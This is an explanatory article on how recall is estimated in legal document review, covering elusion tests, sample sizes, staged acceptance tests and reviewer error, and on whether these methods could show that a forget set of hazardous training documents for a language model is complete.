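# Recall estimation in legal document review and whether it could certify that a hazardous-content forget set is complete

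## What is recall, and why would a forget set need it?

Recall, a term from information retrieval (the study of how to search stored documents), is the fraction of all the relevant documents in a collection that a search has found. It is hard to measure because a searcher can count the relevant documents the search found but not the ones it missed. If a search finds 8,000 relevant documents, recall is 80% when the collection holds 10,000 of them and 8% when it holds 100,000, and the search results look the same either way. People therefore have to estimate recall, usually by reading a random sample of the documents the search did not return.

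Litigation lawyers have made such estimates for years, and AI developers now face a similar problem. A developer that wants to keep a language model from learning how to make a biological weapon can try to remove every document on the subject from the training data, but someone must then estimate how many remain.

### Searching for evidence in a lawsuit

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can request documents from the other, and the side that receives a request must search its own files and hand over the documents that answer it. Lawyers call this process discovery, or e-discovery when the files are electronic, and a document that answers the request is called responsive. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) explains that a party must hand over every document relevant to the request, even the unimportant ones, unless a privilege such as lawyer-client confidentiality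 protects it. The law requires a reasonable and proportionate effort, not perfection, but a court can punish a party that leaves out responsive documents or buries them under irrelevant ones.

The requesting side has to write its request without seeing the files, and its opponent then searches them. The two sides therefore often dispute whether the search was good enough, and a recall estimate is one of the few pieces of evidence both can argue over.

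Until the files became electronic, junior lawyers read everything, a method called linear review. Oard and Webber collect reported reading speeds of about 12 to 67 documents an hour. At 50 an hour, one person would need 20,000 hours, or roughly ten working years, to read a million documents. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 survey by the RAND Institute for Civil Justice in which reading and classifying documents made up about 73% of the cost of producing them.

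The first remedy was keyword search. The lawyers list search terms, read the documents that contain them and set the others aside. The documents that a search discards or never shows to a reviewer form the null set, and everyone presumes, without reading them, that they are not responsive.

Technology-assisted review (TAR) replaces the list of terms with a trained classifier or a language model, which ranks or selects documents for people to read. Logistic regression, a widely used classifier, learns from documents that reviewers have labelled. It estimates how well each word or phrase separates responsive documents from the rest, then combines those estimates into a probability that each unread document is responsive.

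In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) divide TAR into two kinds of workflow. In a two-phase review, the team first trains a classifier and then uses it to select documents. Reviewers label a training set, the software fits a classifier to it, and the team tests the classifier on a control set, a separate random sample that reviewers have labelled but that isn't used for training. If the predictions and labels disagree too often, the reviewers label more training documents and the team repeats the process. Once the results are good enough, the classifier scores the whole collection, people read the documents above a cut-off score, and the rest become the null set.

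A one-phase review, also known as continuous active learning, has no separate training stage. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes it as a loop. The team starts with one or a few responsive documents, which it may write for the purpose. The classifier ranks all the other documents, reviewers read some of the top-ranked ones, and their decisions immediately become training data. The loop repeats until very few of the top-ranked documents are responsive and those few add nothing new or important. There is no fixed cut-off, so someone has to decide when the review has reached that point.

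Language-model review mostly follows the two-phase pattern, with a written prompt in place of the training set. A lawyer writes a prompt describing what counts as responsive, and the model labels a control set. Reviewers label the same documents without seeing the model's labels. The lawyer revises the prompt until the two sets of labels agree well enough to run the model over the whole collection.

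### Recall, precision and elusion from one table

Every measure in this field is calculated from four counts. Suppose a company holds 100,000 documents, 2,000 of them are relevant, and a search selects 5,000.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the search | 1,050 | 3,950 | 5,000 |
| Null set | 950 | 94,050 | 95,000 |
| Whole collection | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

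Prevalence, which lawyers also call richness, is the fraction of the whole collection that is relevant, here 2,000 / 100,000 = 2%. Precision is the fraction of the selected documents that are relevant, 1,050 / 5,000 = 21%. Recall is the fraction of the relevant documents that the search selected, 1,050 / 2,000 = 52.5%. The search missed the other 47.5%.

Elusion is the fraction of the null set that is relevant, 950 / 95,000 = 1%. It is the easiest of these quantities to estimate after a review, since it takes only a random sample of the discarded documents and a count of the relevant ones among them. It is also easy to misread. A lawyer who reports that only 1% of the discarded documents were responsive seems to be reporting a recall of 99%, and in this example the search missed nearly half of what it was supposed to find. The two percentages have different denominators. Elusion divides the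 misses by the size of the null set, which is usually enormous, while recall depends on how the misses compare with the number of relevant documents, which is usually small:

recall = 1 − (elusion × size of null set) / (number of relevant documents)

With the counts above, recall is 1 − (0.01 × 95,000) / 2,000 = 52.5%. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with a million documents in which elusion is 5% and recall is 55%. In the extreme case, if 1% of a collection is relevant and a party discards all of it unread, elusion is 1% and recall is zero. So an elusion figure is of little use unless it is compared with the prevalence, and the rarer the relevant documents are, the better it makes the review look.

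Recall alone can mislead, because a search that selects everything has a recall of 100%. Quoting recall without precision, or without saying which steps of the review it covers, can make a method look much better or worse than it is. Grossman and Cormack distinguish the recall of a single step from end-to-end recall, which counts a document as found only if every step keeps it. If keyword culling, TAR and human reading each keep 85% of the responsive documents that reach them, end-to-end recall is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%.

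A recall figure depends on which steps of the review it covers. The law firm Redgrave tested two products of the software company Relativity on 45,004 documents from an archive of the opioid industry, and reported 88% recall for the language-model tool and 64% for the older active-learning tool. Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and found that the two figures covered different steps. For the older tool, a document counted as found only if junior reviewers had also coded it responsive, while the language model's figure included no such human check. With the check applied to both, recall was 64% for the older tool and 59.5% for the language model. With the check removed from both, it was 97.2% and 88%. The older tool reached 97.2% by selecting 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection, so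 that figure is less impressive than it sounds. Cormack and Grossman hold the trademark on continuous active learning and are hardly neutral about its rivals, but their objection to Redgrave's comparison does not depend on which method is better.

Before any search begins, the parties also limit what these numbers cover by deciding whose files to collect, from which dates and in which formats. Oard and Webber point out that people normally calculate recall on the resulting collection, so responsive documents that nobody collected do not count as missed.

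### The lawyers who thought they had 75%

The most famous measurement in the field, and one of the earliest, comes from *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985). It studied lawyers using STAIRS, an IBM full-text search program, on just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. The lawyers were defending a large corporate lawsuit. Blair's retrospective on the study, *STAIRS Redux* (1996), describes the lawsuit as a $237 million claim against the contractors who built the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, over cost overruns, missed deadlines and poor performance.

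The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information and said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. Two paralegals who knew the case turned the requests into keyword queries and sent back what they found. The lawyers read the results and asked for further searching as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, which meant believing that it had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then measured 40 of the searches and used the other 11 to check their own methods. Precision averaged 79%. Recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%.

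To calculate the 20%, they had to estimate how many relevant documents the lawyers had missed. For most requests, under 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of manageable size from the whole database would have caught only a handful. They sampled instead from the parts of the database where missed documents were most likely to be. Blair's later article describes how they built these subsets. If a successful query required the terms A, B, C and D, they looked at the documents that contained A, B and C but not D, then those with A, B and D but not C, and so on through the other combinations. A four-term query gives 14 such subsets, which don't overlap with each other or with the documents already retrieved. The same lawyers then judged random samples from the subsets, without knowing that these differed from ordinary search results.

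Blair and Maron did not count relevant documents outside the subsets, so the true number of misses was probably higher and the true recall lower. They treat their recall figures as maximum values and say they may not have found even half of the unretrieved relevant documents. If they found exactly half, average recall would drop from 20% to about 11%.

The searches failed because the people who wrote the documents had not used the words the searchers expected. One request concerned an accident. Its critics called it an accident, but those who might have been to blame wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and some letters mentioned only "the subject of your last letter". In another case, the searchers found four more names in the files for a device known as "trap correction". The last they found was "air truck", and they stopped after more than 40 hours because they had run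 out of time.

The lawyers had no way to notice any of this, because about four in five of the documents they saw were relevant. Blair uses the information scientist Don Swanson's phrase "fallacy of abundance" for the feeling that little can remain hidden when so much has turned up. He also warns that an evaluator who makes only a feeble attempt to find the missed documents will find few of them, and will therefore report high recall.

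The 20% comes from one database in one lawsuit, searched with the tools of the early 1980s, so it is no guide to what a modern classifier achieves. The recall of keyword search has varied a good deal in later tests. At the Text REtrieval Conference, a US government programme for testing search methods, it averaged 57% in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008, according to figures that Grossman and Cormack collect. There is better later support for the finding that searchers overestimate their recall. Grossman and Cormack also cite a 2009 experiment in which most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, when average recall was 7%.

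### The same problem in science

Medical researchers face the problem when they write systematic reviews, which try to gather every study on a question, such as whether a drug works, and weigh the results together. A database search returns thousands of articles, only a few of which belong in the review, and missing a trial can skew the conclusion. Lewis and colleagues name litigation and systematic reviews as the two main uses of TAR. Reviewers have to decide for themselves when they have searched enough, because there is no opposing party to challenge the search.

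### Forget sets

A forget set is the group of documents whose influence a developer wants to keep out of an AI model or remove from it later. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which the forget set S_f is a subset of the training data S, and the retain set is everything else, S \ S_f.

A developer can use a forget set before or after training. Filtering means deleting the forget set and training the model on the remaining data, called the retain set. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing documents flagged for proxy knowledge about biological threats, to see whether the resulting language model would durably lack that knowledge. Unlearning starts from a model trained on all the data and tries to remove the forget set's influence. The surest method is to retrain from scratch on the retain set, which is usually too expensive, so most research looks for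 cheaper approximations. The retrained model is still the standard for these methods. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, defines exact unlearning as producing a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the forget set.

At their best, filtering and unlearning both produce a model trained on the retain set. Let H be all the truly hazardous documents in the training data. The retain set still contains every document in H that is outside S_f. The recall of the forget set is the fraction of H that is in S_f, and the missed share is one minus recall, the fraction of H that stays in the training data unrecognised. If H contains 20,000 documents and recall is 95%, even perfect filtering or unlearning leaves a model trained on 1,000 hazardous documents. A proof that the unlearning was exact would still be correct, because it covers only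 the documents in S_f.

Research on corrective unlearning already deals with incomplete forget sets. In this setting, someone has tampered with part of the training data and the developer has identified only some of the bad samples. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) uses γ for the fraction identified, which is recall, and notes that retraining is no longer the gold standard here because manipulated samples may remain in the retain set. In the experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), popular unlearning methods, and even retraining on the remaining data, failed to restore accuracy on the affected part of the domain unless the developer had identified nearly all of the manipulated data. One method, SSD, did undo one type of poisoning from a partial list. A few missed samples may matter less when the forget set is ordinary text about pathogens, which,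 unlike tampered data, wasn't created to do damage.

A developer who wants a model to lack hazardous knowledge, and not merely withhold it, needs a complete list of the documents that contain it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data, from suppression, which acts on a trained model's outputs. Suppression depends less on a complete list because it targets the information rather than the particular documents that carried it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", accepts that suppression is often enough when the only goal is to control outputs. But the influence of the training data can survive suppression. Adversarial prompting may bring it out again, and it can persist as capabilities that do not depend on reproducing any particular text.

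It is not settled whether a forget set should consist of documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) applies the words "forget" and "retain" to capabilities, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Its results suggest that models can learn effectively from short passages inside longer documents. One dangerous paragraph in an otherwise harmless textbook may therefore matter, and a reviewer who labels whole documents has to either discard the textbook or let the paragraph through.

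The two settings also differ in what happens to a missed document. In a lawsuit the other side never sees it, but in a training set the model is trained on it. A recall figure for a forget set would therefore have to support two claims. The first is the statistical claim that the developer has found a stated fraction of the hazardous documents, at a stated confidence, in a collection far larger than any lawsuit's and with a far smaller proportion of relevant documents. The second is that a model trained on the remaining documents lacks the dangerous capability, which no count of documents establishes by itself.

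## How is recall estimated from a sample?

Review teams commonly estimate recall from one of three kinds of sample: a random sample of the whole collection, a control set that reviewers label before the search, or an elusion sample drawn from the null set after the search. All three methods assume that reviewers label every sampled document correctly, but reviewers make mistakes.

Some of the sample has to come from the null set. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labelling selected documents, however many, cannot put a limit on the misses. Suppose a team labels every document its search selected and reads nothing else. It would see the same labels whether none of the null set was relevant or all of it was, so any method it uses must give the same answer in both cases. To be safe in the second case, that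 answer must be that the whole null set may be relevant. The lawyers in the STAIRS study were in this position.

### A random sample of the whole collection

The simplest method ignores the search results at first. The team draws documents at random from the entire collection, reads them and sets the irrelevant ones aside. The relevant ones that remain are a random sample of all the relevant documents, so the share of them that the search found is an estimate of recall:

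recall ≈ (relevant documents in the sample that the search found) / (relevant documents in the sample)

E-discovery practitioners call this the direct method. In an example from Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, the sample contains 400 relevant documents, and the search had found 300 of them. Estimated recall is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 70.5% to 79.2%.

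That interval runs from the lowest to the highest true recall that could plausibly have produced the result. If true recall were 70.5%, a sample of 400 relevant documents would have a 2.5% chance of including 300 or more that the search had found. If it were 79.2%, the sample would have a 2.5% chance of including 300 or fewer. This is called a Clopper-Pearson interval, and over many repeated samples at least 95% of such intervals contain the true value. The width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the margin from 5 points to 2.5 takes 1,600 relevant documents instead of 400.

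The direct method works however the team searched. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend it for reviews that send some documents to people and others to a classifier or a language model, because one sample covers the combined result. The method is inefficient when relevant documents are rare. If 1% of the collection is relevant, about 99 of every 100 documents the team reads for the sample contribute nothing to the estimate.

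### A control set coded before the search

The calculation is the same for a control set. Because reviewers label the control set at the start, the team can estimate recall at any cut-off score before anyone reads the rest of the collection. If the control set contains 100 relevant documents, of which 80 score above 0.4 and 90 score above 0.2, estimated recall is 80% at the first cut-off and 90% at the second. The team can then decide whether the extra ten percentage points justify the extra reading.

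Language-model review uses control sets in much the same way. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest testing a prompt on about 1,000 random documents before running it on the full collection, if enough of the collection is relevant. At a prevalence of 2%, those 1,000 documents would include about 20 relevant ones. If the model found 16 of the 20, estimated recall would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 56% to 94%.

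If a team uses its control set to guide its search, the set no longer gives an unbiased estimate of recall. When someone tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the highest recall on the control set, that score is partly luck, and recall on the rest of the collection will probably be lower. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore advise drawing a fresh sample for the final estimate if the team has used the control set to decide whether to continue training. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees require the team to finalize its search before it looks at the labels. If the team then uses those labels to improve the search, it needs new ones to measure the improved version.

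Control sets also go out of date, because lawyers often add documents to a collection during a review or change their minds about what is relevant. And the team can't train the classifier on labels it reserves for testing. The second problem is one reason many practitioners now prefer elusion tests, according to *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, an article by the e-discovery specialist Lilith Bat-Leah for ACEDS, a professional association in the field.

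### An elusion sample

An elusion sample comes from the null set alone, after the review. Let F be the number of relevant documents found and N the size of the null set. The team reads n random documents from the null set, and r of them turn out to be relevant. Estimated elusion is e = r / n, the estimated number of misses is e × N, and

recall = F / (F + e × N)

The earlier example of 100,000 documents gives 1,050 / (1,050 + 950), the same 52.5% as before. The team doesn't need to know the prevalence, because the total in the formula is the documents found plus the estimated misses.

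It does need F, the number of relevant documents found. If people have read every selected document, they have already counted F. If they haven't, the team needs a second sample, drawn from the selected documents. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, 2023 guidelines from an AI policy organisation and an engineering association, sets default sample sizes of 400 selected documents and 3,400 from the null set. The team multiplies the relevant fraction of each sample by the size of the set it came from to estimate the number of relevant documents found and the number missed. Recall is the number found divided by the sum of the two. The null-set sample is much larger because most of the uncertainty comes from it.

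The same elusion result can be consistent with very different levels of recall. In an example from ACEDS, a team reads 383 documents from a null set of 100,000 and finds five relevant, so it has probably missed between 400 and 3,000. Recall is then probably between 91% and 99% if the team had already found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% if it had found only 4,000.

Ahmadia and colleagues work through a case with low prevalence. A collection holds 500,000 documents, and an early random sample puts prevalence at about 2%, or about 10,000 relevant documents. The review selects 8,500 documents and leaves 491,500 in the null set. The team reads 1,500 documents from the null set and finds 10 relevant.

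1. Elusion is 10 / 1,500, or about 0.67%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.35% to 1.2%.
2. Multiplying by 491,500 gives about 3,290 missed documents, with a range of 1,720 to 5,900.
3. If 3,290 of the 10,000 relevant documents are missing, recall is 67%, with an interval of about 41% to 83%.

Reading 1,500 documents takes a lot of work, and the result is still too imprecise to distinguish a poor review from a good one. This is because the estimate is based on only 10 relevant documents, and by chance the sample could easily have contained 5 or 18.

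Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the prevalence as known. Suppose the early sample also had 1,500 documents, 30 of them relevant. The 95% interval for prevalence would then be about 1.35% to 2.84%, so the collection could hold from 6,750 to 14,200 relevant documents. With 3,290 misses, recall could be from 51% to 77%, even without allowing for the uncertainty in elusion.

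The team could avoid the problem by counting F, the number of relevant documents among the 8,500 selected, which the example doesn't give. If people read all 8,500 and found 6,710 relevant documents, recall would be 6,710 / (6,710 + 3,290), or 67% again. The interval would narrow to between 53% and 80%, because each additional miss would also raise the estimated total, which was previously fixed at 10,000.

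### How much elusion a recall target allows

A team with a recall target can work out in advance how much elusion it can tolerate. Call the target t. Setting recall equal to t and rearranging gives

t = F / (F + e × N)

F + e × N = F / t

e = F(1 − t) / (tN)

ACEDS applies this to whichever of its two collections has the lower share of relevant documents, where F is 4,000, N is 100,000 and the target is 75%. The largest elusion that meets the target is 4,000 × 0.25 / (0.75 × 100,000), or 1.33%. If the review had found 30,000 relevant documents instead of 4,000, the limit would be 10%. The acceptable elusion rate therefore varies between reviews.

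The next step is to choose a sample that can show elusion to be below the limit. If the sample contains no relevant documents at all, a shortcut called the rule of three applies. When true elusion is e, a random document from the null set is irrelevant with probability 1 − e, and n of them are all irrelevant with probability (1 − e)^n. The largest e for which that probability is still 5% is

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

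which is always slightly less than 3 / n. A team that finds no relevant document among n can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that elusion is below about 3 / n: 2% for 150 documents, 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000.

A sample of about 225 documents with none relevant would be enough for the 1.33% limit. ACEDS recommends reading 1,078 and accepting up to seven relevant ones, because a good review is more likely to pass with the larger sample. If true elusion were 0.5%, well within the limit, a sample of 225 would contain no relevant documents only about a third of the time, while a sample of 1,078 would contain seven or fewer about four times in five.

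Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample from the null set may contain no relevant documents and give a false impression of perfect recall. The formula then returns exactly 100%, and the usual plus-or-minus margin doesn't reveal the uncertainty, because it depends on the fraction observed and is zero when that fraction is zero. In the collection of 100,000 documents, finding no relevant documents in a sample of 300 from the null set would show only that elusion is below 1%. That still allows 950 missed documents against 1,050 found, a recall of 52.5%.

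Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to combine limits of this kind into a minimum value for recall. In their example, a search selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers read 300 of the other 70,000 and find none relevant, so at 97.5% confidence the search has missed at most 853 relevant sentences. They also read 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant, so at 97.5% confidence the selected set contains at least 4,983 relevant sentences. With at least 95% confidence, both limits hold and recall is at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or 85%. One relevant sentence among the 300 would have raised the limit on misses to 1,287 and lowered the minimum recall to 79%. Two would have lowered it to 75%.

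They also prove that a more complex procedure can't save much reading compared with a plain random sample. Suppose a null set of N documents contains nothing relevant, and a team wants to show with 95% confidence that it contains fewer than m relevant documents. Any procedure that is valid for every possible collection, and that always succeeds when the null set contains nothing relevant, must read at least 0.95 × N / m null-set documents on average. A plain random sample needs at most about 3 × N / m. For example, to show that 95,000 documents contain fewer than 100 relevant ones, a plain sample takes about 2,800 documents, and any such procedure takes at least 900 on average.

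### Why 385 documents are rarely enough

Many review protocols ask for a sample of about 385 documents. The number comes from the standard formula for estimating a percentage to within 5 points at 95% confidence:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

Here 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence, and 0.5 is the percentage at which sampling error is greatest. (The 383 in the ACEDS example is the same figure with a small adjustment for a collection of 100,000.) The formula is correct, but people often apply it to the wrong documents. Recall is a percentage of the relevant documents, so as Ahmadia and colleagues point out, the 385 have to be relevant documents. A random sample of 385 documents of any kind contains far fewer. To find 385 relevant ones, the team has to read about 385 divided by the prevalence:

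| Prevalence | Relevant documents in a random sample of 385 | Documents to read to find 385 relevant ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 39 | 3,850 |
| 1% | about 4 | 38,500 |
| 0.1% | usually none | 385,000 |

The table leaves out the size of the collection because, as The Future Society/IEEE explain, it hardly affects sampling error as long as the sample is a small part of the collection. Sampling error depends instead on the size of the sample. At 1% prevalence, a billion documents need no larger a sample than a million, though hazardous documents in a training corpus may be much rarer than 1%.

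The figures are a worst case because they assume recall is near 50%. If recall is about 80%, 246 relevant documents give the same margin, and at 90%, 138 do. At 1% prevalence, that still means reading 24,600 or 13,800 documents.

Some practitioners tried to avoid the expense by estimating the numerator and denominator of recall separately, from two random samples of 385 documents each. Dimm cites a simulation by Grossman and Cormack in which this method, at 1% prevalence, gave estimates that were off by 25 points or more. Both samples contained few relevant documents, and dividing one uncertain number by another increased the error. Dimm had shown earlier that getting a correct 5-point margin of error from one such method requires at least as large a sample as the direct method.

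If the team has counted F, an elusion sample needs fewer documents than the direct method, but the reduction is modest. When the null set is nearly the whole collection, the sample needed for a given margin is roughly the direct method's sample multiplied by the recall, so at 75% recall the team reads a quarter fewer documents. ACEDS's comparison shows a larger reduction, with 1,078 documents for the elusion test against about 5,000 for a control set, in a collection where true recall is 89%. About half of that reduction came from accepting a wider interval. The control set would have a margin of 5 points either way, while the elusion test, with three relevant documents in the sample, put recall between 83% and 99%. For a 5-point margin, the elusion sample would need about 3,000 documents.

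A wider interval may be acceptable. If the target is 75%, a range of 83% to 99% is enough to show that the review met it. The Future Society/IEEE similarly say that a small margin of error isn't the purpose of the exercise. They also concede that when prevalence is extremely low, there may be no sample size that is both affordable and large enough to give a useful margin, and that the parties then have to look for other evidence.

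### A test that can stop early

Lawyers often need only a verdict on whether recall was high enough, and that can take much less reading than an estimate. The cheapest test is to accept the review if a sample from the null set contains no relevant documents. Dimm calculates that a sample of about 12 / prevalence is enough to keep the chance of accepting a review with recall below 70% to 2.5%. At 1% prevalence, that is 1,200 documents instead of 40,000. (Dimm rounds 385 up to 400.)

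Good reviews fail the test too. By Dimm's formula, a review with 80% recall would pass less than one time in ten, and recall has to exceed 94% before passing becomes more likely than failing. A team that fails can't simply test another sample, because each extra attempt raises the chance that a bad review will pass by luck.

Dimm's alternative is a test in up to five stages. The team reads random documents from the whole collection until it has 25 relevant ones, then counts how many of them the review had produced, meaning found and handed over. A very high count ends the test with acceptance and a very low one ends it with rejection. Anything in between sends the team on to the next stage, with a larger sample and narrower limits. These are the limits for a test that separates reviews above 75% recall from those below it:

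| Relevant documents read so far | Reject if the review had produced | Accept if the review had produced |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 or fewer | 24 or more |
| 50 | 32 or fewer | 43 or more |
| 100 | 69 or fewer | 82 or more |
| 200 | 145 or fewer | 156 or more |
| 400 | 300 or fewer | 301 or more |

Dimm chose all the limits together so that the whole test has at most a 2.5% chance of a wrong verdict when true recall is under 70% or over 80%. The verdict is less reliable between those values. A review with exactly 75% recall passes about half the time, so a team that considers 75% good enough should set the dividing line at 70% or lower.

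The number of documents a team must read depends on how far true recall is from the dividing line. With the line at 75%, the average is about 50 / prevalence if true recall is 90%, 183 / prevalence if it is 80%, and 272 / prevalence if it is exactly 75%. At 1% prevalence, those are about 5,000, 18,300 and 27,200 documents. Across all the dividing lines that Dimm tabulates, the average ranges from 25 / prevalence to about 340 / prevalence. Even a team that reaches the last stage reads no more than the 400 / prevalence required for an ordinary estimate. If a party raises its recall well above the line, the shorter test offsets part of the extra effort.

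However, the test doesn't estimate recall. A team that stops at the first stage with 24 out of 25 relevant documents found can't report a recall of 96%, because the test is more likely to stop early when the sample happens to overstate recall. The number of documents needed is also still inversely proportional to prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, even the shortest possible test takes about 25,000 documents.

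### Sampling by classifier score

The classifier's scores can make a sample more efficient. In stratified sampling, the team divides the documents into bands by score, reads a random sample from each band, multiplies each band's relevant fraction by its size and adds up the results. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that this saves labels because the estimate for a band where almost everything or almost nothing is relevant varies little between samples, so the team can read more documents from the mixed bands instead. A bad classifier makes the method less efficient, but it doesn't make the estimated number of relevant documents too high or too low on average, because people still decide which sampled documents are relevant.

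*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) used a simulation to measure the gain from sampling by score band. The Reserve Bank of Australia keeps notes of its conversations with businesses, and its staff wanted to know how well a language model could find the paragraphs about wages, about 7% of the total. They simulated 400,000 paragraphs with a true recall of 95% and compared two ways of choosing 600 to read: entirely at random, or 60 from each of ten score bands. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates from both methods averaged about 95%, but their spread was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with score bands. The paper labels these figures variances, though they match the standard deviations expected from samples of this size. A purely random sample would have needed about 3,500 paragraphs to achieve the smaller spread.

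The size of that gain depends on how the simulation treated low scores. Based on spot checks, the staff assumed that paragraphs scoring below 0.6 were very rarely about wages. The lowest band held about 70% of the collection, or 280,000 paragraphs, but each sample included only 60 of them, so each sampled paragraph represented about 4,700. If none of the 60 were about wages, the rule of three would show only that fewer than 5% of the band were. That would allow up to 14,000 misses in a collection with roughly 27,000 relevant paragraphs. The estimates were stable because the simulated classifier almost never gave a relevant paragraph a very low score. A classifier trained without examples of the phrase "air truck" might give very low scores to every document that used it, and a reviewer who read 60 documents from the lowest band would probably see none of them.

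## What happens to the estimate when reviewers make mistakes?

A one-phase review ends with three groups of documents: those that reviewers coded relevant, those that they coded not relevant, and the null set, which nobody read. An elusion sample comes only from the null set. If a reviewer mistakenly codes a relevant document not relevant, it goes into the second group, and no elusion sample of any size can include it.

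The formula recall = F / (F + e × N) also takes F, the number of relevant documents found, from the reviewers' coding. Mistakes in either direction therefore raise the estimate, because irrelevant documents coded relevant inflate F and relevant documents coded not relevant are not counted as misses. In continuous active learning, relevant documents coded not relevant also become training data, so the classifier gives similar documents lower scores and may leave them in the null set.

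### Sampling all three groups

Douglas Forrest, an e-discovery consultant who advises plaintiffs, works through an example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Reviewers have read a million documents out of 5 million, and someone then checks a random sample from each of the three groups:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
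| Coded responsive | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Coded not responsive | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Null set | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 3,000 | 690 | 605,000 |

With the null-set sample alone, estimated recall is 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. With all three samples, it is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Sampling error is about 2.6 points either way, so it can't explain the difference. Nearly all the drop comes from the 300,000 responsive documents that reviewers read and rejected. Correcting only for the 25,000 documents wrongly coded as responsive would lower the estimate from 76% to 74%.

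Forrest invented these numbers, and they are pessimistic. The reviewers in the example recognise only 225,000 (43%) of the 525,000 responsive documents they read. Reviewers in a real test described below recognised about two thirds, and at that rate recall in the example would be about 58%.

The sample sizes in the example come from a 2018 order in an antitrust lawsuit, *In re Broiler Chicken*. Maura Grossman wrote the order as special master, an outside expert whom a judge appoints to help manage a case. Its design is the best-known stratified validation sample, and judges in later cases have ordered it too. In Forrest's example, the null set gets the largest sample because each responsive document in that sample represents 2,000 documents, compared with 500 for one from the group coded responsive.

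The design also requires blinding, so the person who judges the 3,000 documents doesn't know which group a document came from or how anyone coded it before. Without blinding, a reviewer who reads a sample from the null set knows that it isn't supposed to contain anything relevant. The reviewer also usually works for the side that wants a high recall figure. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but answered correctly only when the questioner knew the answer, because it was responding to the questioner's unintended cues.

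### The two methods on the same lawsuit

*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared elusion tests with blinded stratified samples in a real case, a claim of about $1 billion over the collapse of an Irish insurance company. Ten barristers searched 169,000 documents for ten groups of requests, once with a continuous active learning tool that Grossman and Cormack devised and once with a leading commercial product. Each search was to end when fewer than 5% of the documents in three consecutive batches of 200 were relevant.

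An independent reviewer then read a blinded sample. Its categories recorded which tool had found a document and how the barristers had coded it, with 400 documents from each of ten categories and 1,600 from those that neither tool had found. For the commercial product, the barristers also carried out the elusion test that its maker recommended, and a different pair of barristers then judged the same elusion sample again. The lawsuit settled before the team could finish, so only six groups of requests have results from both methods:

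| Request group | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, different reviewers | Blinded stratified sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

The original reviewers' elusion tests overstated recall by 16 to 36 points in five groups and understated it by 14 in the sixth. Using different reviewers did not solve the problem. For group 7 the error grew from 25 points to 51, and for group 9 the estimate went from 36 points too high to 15 too low. Some of this variation is probably chance, since a few relevant documents in an elusion sample can change the estimate a lot.

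The size of the gaps is less certain than the table suggests. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, describes the same project and gives the same elusion figures but different blinded ones. Its blinded figure for group 3 is 88% instead of 69%, which shrinks that group's gap from 20 points to one. In the other four groups with overestimates, the gap is still 15 to 32 points. O'Halloran and colleagues also print a formula that adds up the relevant documents in the samples, without mentioning that each count has to be scaled to the size of its category.

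The researchers were not neutral either. Grossman and Cormack took part in the study, and the team needed to convince an Irish court that its own tool was at least as good as the commercial one. The team ran elusion tests only on the commercial tool, so we can't tell how much the same test would have overstated the recall of its own.

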